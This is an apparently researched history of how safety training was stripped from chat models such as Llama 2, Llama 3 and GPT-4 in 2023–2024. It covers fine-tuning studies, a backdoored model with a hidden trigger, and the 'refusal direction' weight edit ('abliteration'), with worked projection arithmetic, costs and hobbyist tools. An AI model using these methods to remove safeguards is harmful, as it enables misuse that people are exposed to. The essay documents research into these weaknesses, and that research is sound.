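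On 13 September 2023, Tristan Harris told a closed meeting on AI that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. He said the model had then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies. He was one of more than 20 technology executives, civil rights leaders and consumer advocates whom Senator Chuck Schumer had invited to the meeting. More than two-thirds of the Senate attended, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which developed Llama 2, was in the room when Harris spoke.

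Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The report attributes this reply to two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and Meta declined to comment. In the text of his opening statement, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he had agreed that Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards. He also argued, in a passage the Press Herald quotes, that open source "democratizes access" to AI tools and helps level the playing field. Harris said in a statement that by releasing the model Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

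Harris's is the earliest dated claim in this history that someone had removed the developer's own safety training from Llama 2, and it came from a campaigning organisation rather than a hobbyist. It is weak evidence, because the report does not describe the method, count refusals before and after, or specify whether the team started from the chat version or the base version, which had no safety training to remove. On 13 September the public had only Harris's word for it. The price and the hours make the claim plausible, and academics tested the removal of Llama 2's safeguards under controlled conditions the following month.

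A model that no longer refuses will respond to a request for dangerous instructions, but the response may be wrong or incomplete in ways that a layperson would not notice. The report mentions no expert check of the weapon instructions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had testified to Congress that his company's most advanced models, which were more capable than Llama 2, could not yet give reliable instructions for making biological weapons. Harris's team may well have removed the refusals without getting usable instructions.

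Zuckerberg questioned how much difference a model stripped of its safety controls would make to someone who already had a search engine. He is not reported to have denied that the controls could be stripped. His argument is a serious one, and people who defend open weights still rely on it, but it makes the safety training irrelevant. If the information is harmless because it is already public, refusing to give it protects nobody. The ease of removing the refusal matters if collecting and explaining the information adds some danger.

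His silence on the point does not prove that he already knew refusals were cheap to remove. He may have doubted Harris's claim and preferred to argue about its importance. Later that month, two people familiar with Meta told a reporter it was to be expected that Llama 2 could produce such instructions. One added that the same would be true of any language model above a certain size unless its developer deliberately weakened it, as companies do with products like ChatGPT. These remarks were anonymous and made after the meeting, and they concern what the model could do more than how easily its refusals could be removed. The meeting is firmer evidence that by 13 September 2023, the person with the final say over Meta's releases had heard that a small team could strip Llama 2's safeguards for $800.

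## Controlled studies of fine-tuning, October to December 2023

In October 2023, the month after Tristan Harris told the Senate meeting that his team had stripped Llama 2's safety controls, researchers began to publish figures on how easily this could be done. By the end of the year, at least six papers had found in tests that fine-tuning removed or weakened a chat model's refusals. The most comprehensive, by Qi and colleagues, also tested the effects of fine-tuning without harmful intent.

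### How Qi and colleagues measured harm

The team, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford, tested two models. They downloaded Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and fine-tuned it with Meta's published recipe. They had to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples to OpenAI, whose service let them choose only how many times the training went through the data. Neither result therefore depended on special skill at training models.

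They built the test from 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, ranging from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. They collected 30 requests for each category, 330 in all. They left out some prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis, because OpenAI's models mostly complied with those requests anyway.

GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does everything the user asked), using the company's policy, the request and a scoring guide. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of the 330 replies that scored 5. This is a strict measure, since a reply that contains clearly prohibited material but does not quite give the user what they wanted scores 4 and does not count.

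Qi and colleagues did not rely on counting stock refusal phrases because this method misclassified some answers. One fine-tuned model, asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, wrote an article that found no link. The phrase count marked this as harmful because the model had not refused. Another model explained how to attack a website but added that such attacks were illegal, and the phrase count marked the answer as a refusal because of the warning. GPT-4 classified both answers correctly.

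### Harmful, disguised and harmless training data

The researchers fine-tuned both models on three kinds of data. The first was openly harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The second was implicitly harmful data, which taught the model to put obedience first but contained nothing that a filter would recognise as dangerous. The third was harmless data from three popular public collections that people use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images.

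| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
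| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the model different standing instructions for each kind of data, and used the same instructions before and after training. For the implicitly harmful data, they tried several lengths of training, and the table gives the highest figure.

Training on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents at OpenAI. The examples had less effect on Llama 2 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a detail that summaries of the study tend to omit. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) says both models responded to "most harmful prompts" after ten examples, but on the strict measure Llama 2 responded to exactly half.

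OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not catch any of the 100 openly harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst score, so a better filter was clearly possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other filter the team tried flagged the implicitly harmful examples. Testing a model after training can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues built a model that passed their standard test, complying with 4.2% of harmful requests, but complied far more often when a request contained a hidden trigger.

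Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but the finding is more awkward for companies that sell fine-tuning because it affects customers who have done nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues give the example of a firm that turns a chat model into a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes that it will still refuse harmful requests. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those subjects less well.

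GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell with longer training on Alpaca, from 31.8% after one pass through the data to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. The researchers think this is probably because the extra passes made the model worse at answering, not because it became safer.

### Why ten examples are enough

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the replies in the training data become more probable. Qi and colleagues write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

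*−Σ log p(target reply | instructions, request; θ + Δθ)*

The sum runs over the training examples, θ stands for the weights before training, and p is the probability that the altered model gives to the target reply. If a model would almost certainly refuse a request, a harmful reply to it starts with a tiny probability, so it adds a large amount to the sum and strongly influences how the weights change. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, making the harmful reply more probable makes others, including the refusal, less probable. With ten examples, Llama 2 needed only five updates to its weights.

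This accounts for the ten requests in the training data. The formula covers only those requests, so the spread of the effect to 330 new ones is an experimental finding. Qi and colleagues made sure that the training examples and the test did not overlap. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, ran a harder test. They trained models on 100 harmful examples that excluded three subjects (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), then asked 200 questions about only those subjects. Llama 2's chat model with 13 billion weights answered none of the questions before training and 99.5% of them afterward. Although the training was all in English, the share of harmful answers also rose from 19.5% to 98.5% when the questions were in Chinese, and from 19.0% to 92.5% when they were in French.

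The most likely reason for the spread is that the same weights produce every reply. A chat model can already follow instructions and has its knowledge from pre-training, so the new examples only have to change whether it answers or refuses. Yang and colleagues cite *LIMA* for a similar idea. Qi and colleagues conclude that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". This is reasonable, but they inferred it from how easily they could reverse the training, which does not show where in the model the changes lie.

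### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why fine-tuning on recipes and homework help would affect refusals.

One possible explanation for why fine-tuning weakens refusals is catastrophic forgetting, which Anthropic's researchers had thought was much less of a problem for large models. The new data has no examples that require the model to refuse, so training that adjusts the weights to fit the new task may also move them away from the values that produced refusals.

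The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. If every training example shows a model doing what the user asks, the training rewards compliance in general, and refusing is a failure to comply. Qi and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 paper on training helpful and harmless assistants for this idea. That paper was the closest thing to a published hint of the effect, but no one followed it up by measuring what fine-tuning on harmless data did to a finished chat model until October 2023.

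The study does not show which explanation is right. Under either one, mixing some refusals into the training data should help, and it did. Adding between 250 and 1,000 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

A more mundane possibility is that some of the "harmless" data was harmful. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found harmful examples in the training data of LLaVA, a family of models that read images as well as text. Removing those examples and retraining the models restored only part of the lost safety. Contamination may therefore explain some of the effect in such datasets, but apparently not all of it.

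The effect can also be much larger than Qi and colleagues found. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reported that harmless data had raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on the same five-point scale. In the October study by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached an average of 2.47 after training on Alpaca. The two studies used different requests and different training data, so these results do not show that GPT-4 was the more fragile model. Even before any harmful training, GPT-3.5 scored 1.13 in the October study and 4.33 in the December one.

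### Larger models and GPT-4

Llama-2-7B-Chat was small even in 2023, and it was possible that larger models would retain their safety training better. Three more papers tested this.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for fine-tuning with fewer computing resources. A model normally multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W. With LoRA, it computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only the much smaller tables A and B. This saves enough memory to train a model with 70 billion weights on one graphics processor. It also produces a small file that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model.

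*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) did the same to the 13-billion-parameter version without this kind of saving. The two papers share three authors, so they are not independent. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then the most capable model available, through a restricted version of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

| Study | Model | Training data | Cost | Harmful requests, before → after | Capability, before → after |
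|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion weights | 100 examples | Up to one hour of a graphics processor's time | Harmful answers: 0% → 99.5% | Average of six tests: 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion weights | Amount withheld | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% → 0.6% | General knowledge: 62% → 63%; common sense: 82% → 83% |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion weights | Amount withheld | Under $200 | Refusals: 99.0% → 2.1% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
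| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 examples | Under $245 | Harmful answers: 6.8% → 94.9% | General knowledge: 82.0% → 81.3%; school mathematics: 37% → 35% |

Larger models were not visibly better protected. The prices make Harris's claim of $800 and a few hours look unsurprising. Gade and colleagues estimate that the computing to pre-train the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost about $553,000. At the same hourly rate, removing its safeguards cost less than 0.04% as much. They had guessed beforehand that fine-tuning would be at least as good at removing safeguards as at adding them.

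The row for Yang and colleagues shows one of the eight models they tested, which came from five organisations. The eight gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before fine-tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. Two were versions of Vicuna, whose refusals were copied from ChatGPT, so their results can be compared with those of Llama 2, whose developer trained it to refuse using human feedback. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Vicuna and Llama 2 gave harmful answers at about the same rate, but both rates were so close to 100% that the test could not have shown whether copied refusals are easier to remove.

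The GPT-4 study is the most informative about where a model's abilities come from after its safety training is removed. Zhan and colleagues used a weaker model to write the harmful answers in their training data, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored about as well as the original on standard tests, far above GPT-3.5. It also answered a question about modifying weapons that, they say, open models struggle with. If GPT-4 had learned its harmful answers from the training data, the weaker model's knowledge should have limited them. It seems much more likely that the examples taught GPT-4 to comply and that the content came from what it already knew.

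The researchers behind these studies disagree about publishing model weights, so shared politics does not explain why their findings agree. *unRLHF*, a post by Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) dated 12 October, presented their work as a case against publishing them. Gade and colleagues submitted the full paper 19 days later. Yang and colleagues favour publishing weights and wanted to warn people who do so.

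### The hobbyists' models in the papers

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues cite any of the hobbyists' uncensored models. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious people might be altering open models in secret, "perhaps already", but hobbyists had been uploading uncensored models under their own names for months. Leaving out the hobbyists' models is partly defensible, since Hartford had not removed refusals from a finished chat model.

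Gade and colleagues compared their own model, BadLlama, with an uncensored WizardLM built on Llama 2, which they describe as the top model of its kind on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The uncensored WizardLM refused 13.3% of 520 harmful instructions, and BadLlama refused 2.1%. They then paid three people to read the models' replies to 783 further requests without knowing which model had written each reply. The uncensored WizardLM complied with 60% to 80% of requests, depending on the subject. BadLlama complied with 99.5% in most subjects and 90% for hate speech.

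Gade and colleagues did not publish their training data, so it is unclear why a model with its safety training removed would refuse less than one that never had any. One possible reason is that leaving refusals out of ordinary data only avoids teaching a model to decline harmful requests, and does not teach it to answer them. Hartford had warned that the models he started from already had some reluctance of their own.

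Gade and colleagues also list uncensored versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Falcon that could already be downloaded, including a Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. They treat these as evidence that people will keep releasing such models. For the GPT-4 study, Zhan and colleagues generated the training data with an uncensored Llama 2 of the same size, which they do not identify further. Fine-tuning on that data removed the refusals from GPT-4, a much stronger model whose weights were never public.

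### What the scores leave out

All of these studies measured whether a model complied, but did much less to establish whether its answers were any good. Qi and colleagues call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and say that judging how realistic and serious the harms are would take experts in each field. They checked GPT-4's marking against human scores, but four of the researchers gave those scores.

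Some of the other studies had people judge how harmful or useful the replies were. In Yang and colleagues' study, two people rated replies from the altered Llama 2 and put 76% in the most harmful of five grades. Gade and colleagues had one person rate how useful the replies were, and BadLlama's came out between "moderately" and "very" helpful. Zhan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it gave useful information, but their test had just 59 requests and one of the researchers labelled the replies.

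The capability scores have a similar gap, because they cover subjects such as school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and a model can do well in these and still be useless to a criminal. Averages can also hide gains and losses on individual tests. The average score of the smaller Baichuan 2, a Chinese model tested by Yang and colleagues, fell only from 49.1 to 48.4, but its reasoning score rose by eight points and its physical common sense score fell by six.

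The table's "before" figures also make the models look more secure than they were. A model might refuse 95% of plainly worded requests, but Lermen and colleagues found that a simple change of wording cut the refusal rates of the unaltered Llama 2 models to between 35% and 55%.

### Whether the result holds for later models

The models in these studies are now old, but later versions of the attack were cheaper. In October 2023, researchers put the cost of removing the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at under $200. In July 2024, *Badllama 3* reported that standard methods did the same to Llama 3 for less than $2.50 in the 70-billion-parameter version and less than 50 cents in the 8-billion-parameter version. Newer methods cut the time to 30 minutes for the larger version and one minute for the smaller.

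According to the update to the International AI Safety Report, fewer than 100 examples could still be enough in late 2025, so the basic result was not limited to the models first tested. The percentages and prices from 2023, however, are not reliable estimates for a model released in 2026.

People probably gain more by removing refusals now than they did in 2023. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, an undated study by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models of several sizes and found that larger models showed more dangerous capability once their safeguards were removed. The 2023 tests on small models would therefore have understated the risk from large ones, even where they measured the loss of refusals correctly.

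### How OpenAI and Meta responded

Most of the papers' evidence about how developers responded comes from the researchers' own accounts. Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI their results before publication, and mention continuing discussions that might lead to new protections. Zhan and colleagues worked on GPT-4 as part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI. They say OpenAI then introduced protections that made the attack harder, including a filter on some harmful requests in the training data, though their own training examples still got through.

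In the December study, OpenAI's filter blocked the openly harmful data for GPT-4 and passed only the harmless data. In October, the company's screening had let through all 100 harmful examples, but those were for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI may have tightened its screening in response to the October result, or it may have been stricter with GPT-4 because it was its best model.

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues report OpenAI saying that it already knew, but the red-teaming project is better evidence than such a statement would be. OpenAI let outsiders try to break GPT-4's safety training through fine-tuning before it offered that service to customers in general, so somebody at the company thought they might succeed. The project also gave OpenAI a measured result for GPT-4 while it could still decide how to sell the service.

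Meta's position is less clear. Its paper on the model, *Llama 2*, published in July 2023, describes three stages of safety training: imitating safe answers, reinforcement learning with a separate reward for safety, and teaching the model to reply as safely without a cautionary instruction as it did with one. Gade and colleagues say Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage alone. Yet Lermen and colleagues point out that the paper does not discuss the possibility that someone would fine-tune the model to undo this training. Meta's user guide recommended fine-tuning Llama 2 for particular products. When Qi and colleagues followed Meta's fine-tuning recipe with harmless data, the model's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

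At least one person at Meta saw the October results early. Qi and colleagues thank Li Chen, of the company's generative AI group, for comments on their draft and on the categories of risk. They do not say whether the results surprised her.

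## The refusal direction and the rise of abliteration, 2023 to 2024

The studies of late 2023 removed refusals by training models on new examples. Meanwhile, a few researchers were learning to change a chat model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while producing a reply. In April 2024 this research led to a way of removing refusals by editing the weights, without training. Hobbyists applied it to Meta's newest model within days and soon called it "abliteration".

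### Steering Llama 2

A chat model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network adjusts. In a model with eight billion weights, the list typically has about 4,000 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions. A property of the text, such as an angry mood, may correspond to a direction in that space. If it does, pushing the activations along that direction should give the output more of that property.

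*Activation Addition* (2023) describes this approach, activation engineering, as adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations without changing its weights. Some earlier methods had to search for a separate steering vector for each input. The 2023 method took the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, which requires little compute for anyone who can read a model's activations.

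Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, tried this on refusals in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, a post of 26 August 2023. She had Claude 2 and GPT-4 write questions with two answers each, one that helped and one that declined. She calculated a "refusal vector" from the activations of Llama 2's smallest chat model on these answers. When she subtracted the vector as the model ran, the model answered questions it normally declined.

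Most of Panickssery's examples were mild. The model wrote that it felt sadness and loved eating cereal, and it listed stereotypes about Italians. Some answers hardly made sense, such as one in which the model wrote that it had many opinions on the Democratic party and then repeated that it was just an AI. She did not count refusals, and she later called the method an early variant that damaged coherence too much to be useful.

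She also noticed that the activations for refusing and complying separated earlier in the network than those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which she had studied before. She wrote that this perhaps meant refusal was "a simpler or shallower concept". This is an early use of "shallow" to describe how a model represents refusal, rather than how easily someone can undo it.

Panickssery wanted to test models, not remove their safeguards. She reasoned that if a small change to a model's activations brings out bad behaviour, a clever prompt might too. One reader commented that her result looked like strong evidence for steering vectors that jailbreak a model, or get it to comply with requests it should refuse. The reader was relieved that outsiders could not do this to GPT-4, because they had no access to its activations. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 did have that access.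 So by August 2023, someone had publicly predicted that changing a model's activations could remove its refusals.

The prediction took some time to come true. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues obtained a refusal vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Adding or subtracting the vector changed which option Llama 2 chose. But the vector did not work well when the model had to write a full reply to a harmful request, which is what someone removing refusals would want.

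In October 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, a broader study of directions inside language models. In one part, they compared the chat model Vicuna's activations on harmful and harmless requests and found directions that distinguished the two with high accuracy. Adding such a direction made Vicuna refuse 8 percentage points more of the harmless requests.

Zou and colleagues also tested jailbreak suffixes, text that users append to a harmful request to make a model comply. The suffixes made Vicuna refuse less often, but its activations still marked the requests as harmful. The direction the researchers had found for harmfulness therefore did not reliably predict whether the model would refuse. The paper reported how to make a model refuse more, but did not report removing its refusals.

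### A single direction

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began by looking for a "refusal circuit", the parts of a network that together produce a refusal. They and their colleagues found its rough outline but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler idea, that many kinds of harmful request might produce the same internal signal and the model refuses whenever that signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

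To find the signal, Arditi and colleagues ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Activations differ from layer to layer, so this gave several candidates. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

An invented example with two numbers per token, instead of thousands, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference, *r*, is (3, 4), and its length is 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing *r* by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. This vector, written *r̂*, is the refusal direction.

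Now take a request with the activation *x* = (2, 6). To find how far *x* extends along the refusal direction, multiply the matching entries and add the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. The notation for this sum is *r̂ᵀx*. Removing that part of *x* means subtracting 6 times *r̂*, which is (3.6, 4.8):

*x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) = (2, 6) − (3.6, 4.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)*

Nothing remains along the refusal direction, because 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. This operation is a projection, like the one earlier researchers had used against gender bias. It removes one of the two dimensions in this example, but only one of 4,000 in a model with 4,000 numbers per token, which helps explain why such a model can still do nearly everything else.

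The example also shows why adding the direction causes refusals. Adding *r* to the harmless average gives (1, −1) + (3, 4) = (4, 3), the harmful average. Later layers then receive roughly what they would for a harmful request, so the model refuses. When the researchers did this to Google's Gemma 7B, it refused to list five books on machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical.

The subtraction that Panickssery used in 2023 moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the signal is there. Subtracting *r* from (2, 6) would leave 1 along the refusal direction, while subtracting it from the harmless average would push that activation to −5.2, far outside its normal range. Projection sets both to zero. Arditi said projection worked so much better partly because most harmless requests in real models are already close to zero along this direction.

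Someone running the model can apply the projection to its activations throughout each reply. Each layer changes the activations by adding its own output, so the researchers could also build the projection into the weights that produce those outputs. The two methods are mathematically equivalent. The edited model adds nothing to its activations along the refusal direction, and people can save and share it like any other model.

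Most of the techniques were familiar by then. Other researchers had already found directions by taking differences between averages, and in 2023 a group had erased information about gender and parts of speech at every layer of a network. Wei and colleagues had already removed refusals without training in February 2024, by deleting selected weights, two months before Arditi and his colleagues announced their result. The new finding was that one direction had so much control over refusals in many different models.

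### Thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test covering ten subjects, including fraud, malware, privacy and physical harm. They counted refusals and had a Meta model classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies across the whole range of models.

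For the opposite test, the researchers added the direction to models given 128 harmless requests. Models that normally answered these requests began to refuse them. The two tests together are better evidence than either alone, because damage to a model might stop it from refusing but would be unlikely to make it refuse harmless requests on ethical grounds.

A comparison on HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, gave less uniform results. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

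| Edited model | With its default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen Chat, 7 billion weights | 79.2% | 74.8% |

Llama 2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's is a short line with no safety rules. The edited Llama 2 could apparently still follow an instruction to be careful, even though it had lost much of its trained tendency to refuse. This fits an earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that safety instructions shift a model's activations along a different direction from the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

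The system prompt protects a company that runs Llama 2 on its own machines and writes the prompt itself. Someone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out, so 79.9% is the more relevant figure for open weights. That is still well below 100%, and it is not evidence that the edit removed every refusal or made every answer harmful.

The refusal direction also helped to explain jailbreak suffixes. The researchers gave one small model a harmful request alone, with a jailbreak suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured how strongly the direction appeared each time. The jailbreak suffix weakened it much more than the random one did. The suffix and the weight edit therefore both seem to work partly by suppressing this direction, although one suffix on one model is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

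To check whether the edit harmed other abilities, Arditi and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. All the models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the margin of error of their original scores. Truthfulness scores fell consistently, as they had in Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning study. Two very different methods lowered the same score, which suggests that the drop comes from losing the refusals rather than from flaws in the edit.

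The researchers acknowledged several limits. They picked the direction using rules of thumb, and a better method might find a cleaner one. They had not tested the leading closed models, and thought that larger or later models might behave differently. They used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed. They used "refusal direction" as a convenient label and made no claim about what the direction means. It may represent harm, danger or something with no human name. It was still unclear how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, and how it turns the signal into a written refusal. Researchers have since disputed whether a single direction is enough.

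### From forum post to "abliteration"

The team first published the finding on 27 April 2024, nine days after Meta released Llama 3, in a preview on a forum for AI safety research, with working code. The preview included tests of refusals and unsafe replies but none of general ability. When a reader asked for some, Arditi agreed that they were important and said the paper would include them. Until the paper appeared seven weeks later, anyone who used the method had to judge its side effects for themselves.

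| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 April | The researchers post their preview and code |
| 1 May | A user uploads an "orthogonalized" Llama 3 |
| 7 May | FailSpy publishes an "abliterated" Llama 3 |
| 4 June | Maxime Labonne announces a tutorial |
| 13 June | Date on the tutorial's page |
| 17 June | The full paper appears |

On 1 May, an anonymous user, hjhj3168 (2024), uploaded *Llama-3-8b-Orthogonalized-exl2*. The researchers used "orthogonalized" to describe weights edited so that their output has no component along a chosen direction. At least one hobbyist had therefore used the method to produce a model within four days of the preview.

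FailSpy, another hobbyist, coined the name that lasted, "abliteration". The history page for his first abliterated model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, dates its description to 7 May. In the model card, he credited the preview by title as the source of the method and encouraged people to read it. He warned that the model might still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics, and that it could have quirks because he had tested it so little.

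He explained the word in the description of a later version, reproduced in *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*. He had combined "ablate", the researchers' term for removing a feature from a model, with "obliterated" to make a new word that would distinguish his models from "uncensored" fine-tunes.

Hartford had left refusals out of a model's training, whereas FailSpy started with the Llama 3 chat model, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and tried to remove only its refusals. He called the result "uncensored in the purest form I can manage". Unlike Hartford's models, an abliterated Llama 3 is therefore direct evidence of how well a developer's own safety training holds up once the weights are public.

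Maxime Labonne, who posts as mlabonne, then brought the method to a much larger audience with his tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, which he announced on 4 June. He had adapted its code from FailSpy's, which was based on the researchers' code. FailSpy had also packaged the method as a software library for people who did not want to deal with the details. When a reader objected to the word "abliteration", Labonne replied that FailSpy had coined it.

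Labonne reported a drop in performance after abliteration and trained his model further to make up for it. He wrote that the finished model had the best general-knowledge score of any model its size on a public leaderboard, but because of the extra training, that score does not show that abliteration alone is harmless. The drop he reported seems to contradict the paper, which found little loss of general ability. Both reports may be accurate, because the researchers and the hobbyists used different models, tests and versions of the edit. FailSpy thought the hobbyists' losses came partly from imprecision in the technique.

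Hobbyists also found uses for the method beyond those in the paper. FailSpy used it to make a version of Llama 3 called MopeyMule, and Labonne cited this model to show that removing refusals was only one of many possible applications. A student tried to erase the concept of "cat" from Llama 3 in the same way and failed. Labonne suggested that a single direction can control refusal but that a concept such as "cat" is probably not so simple. One failed attempt by a beginner is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that everything a model has learned can be removed as easily as refusal.

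Researchers first found the refusal direction, worked out how to edit the weights, and published code. Hobbyists then named the method, applied it to popular models, and taught others to use it. Later, tools automated the process.

### Was it a new danger?

Before publishing, the researchers considered whether they were giving people a new way to misuse open models, and decided that the added risk was small. Earlier studies had already shown that a little fine-tuning could undo safety training, and each of the 13 chat models had a publicly available base model without safety training. They hoped the result would inform decisions about whether to release more powerful models and encourage developers to find sturdier training methods.

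Their first argument is right about what was possible, but it is a weaker guide to what people would do. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and enough computing power to train the model, while the new edit needs neither training nor harmful answers and costs very little even for a large model. More people will use a much easier method even if it achieves nothing new, and the uploads and tutorials that followed within weeks suggest that this happened.

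Some readers doubted that the new method was much of an improvement on fine-tuning. One argued that anyone who approached the problem with an open mind and fine-tuned carefully would probably prefer fine-tuning. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, conceded that the new method might be slightly worse in general, but thought it would be the better choice for people with little memory or computing power. He warned that nobody had yet properly compared what the two methods required. He mentioned that Simon Lermen, who had used fine-tuning to remove Llama 2's safety training the year before, had used the new method on the largest Llama 3 with Arditi's help. Lermen already knew how to fine-tune, so his choice suggests that the new method was at least convenient.

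Nanda worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and did not see this work primarily as a contribution to safety. Interpretability researchers can easily convince themselves that they understand something when they don't. Removing refusals was a practical test of whether the team's account of a model's internals was correct. The edit worked, which supports the account, but a successful edit can show that a direction matters without showing how the model uses it.

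### Who had the result first

Other academics were the first to challenge the team's claim of novelty. In a comment under the preview, a colleague passed on Zou's view that *Representation Engineering* had already shown "exactly this", and that the code published with it included a demonstration that jailbroke a model by adding a harmlessness direction. Zou regarded projection as a special case of the operations his group had used.

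Arditi replied that his team had read the relevant part of the paper carefully before publishing and considered their own findings distinct. They still added a section on earlier work to the preview. Panickssery also thought the result was new. She pointed out that the team had removed refusals with much less damage to coherence, tested many models, and turned the method into an edit of the weights. She had advised on the project and later became an author of the team's paper, so she was not a neutral judge.

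Both sides had a point. Zou's group had found a closely related direction and used it to increase refusals, and if their demonstration worked as described, they had also shown a way to reduce them. Arditi and colleagues were the first to measure the removal of refusals across many models and to show that one direction was enough in each. In the public record, a reader predicted in August 2023 that a small edit could remove refusals, demonstrations followed over the next months, and controlled measurements came in the first half of 2024.

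It is harder to say whether this knowledge came from outside the laboratories. Arditi, who worked independently, discovered that removing one direction was enough and had the idea of building the edit into the weights. But his mentors included laboratory staff. Panickssery, of Anthropic, guided him and Obeso in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and Wes Gurnee of MIT then supervised the project in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, although the paper lists no affiliation for Nanda.

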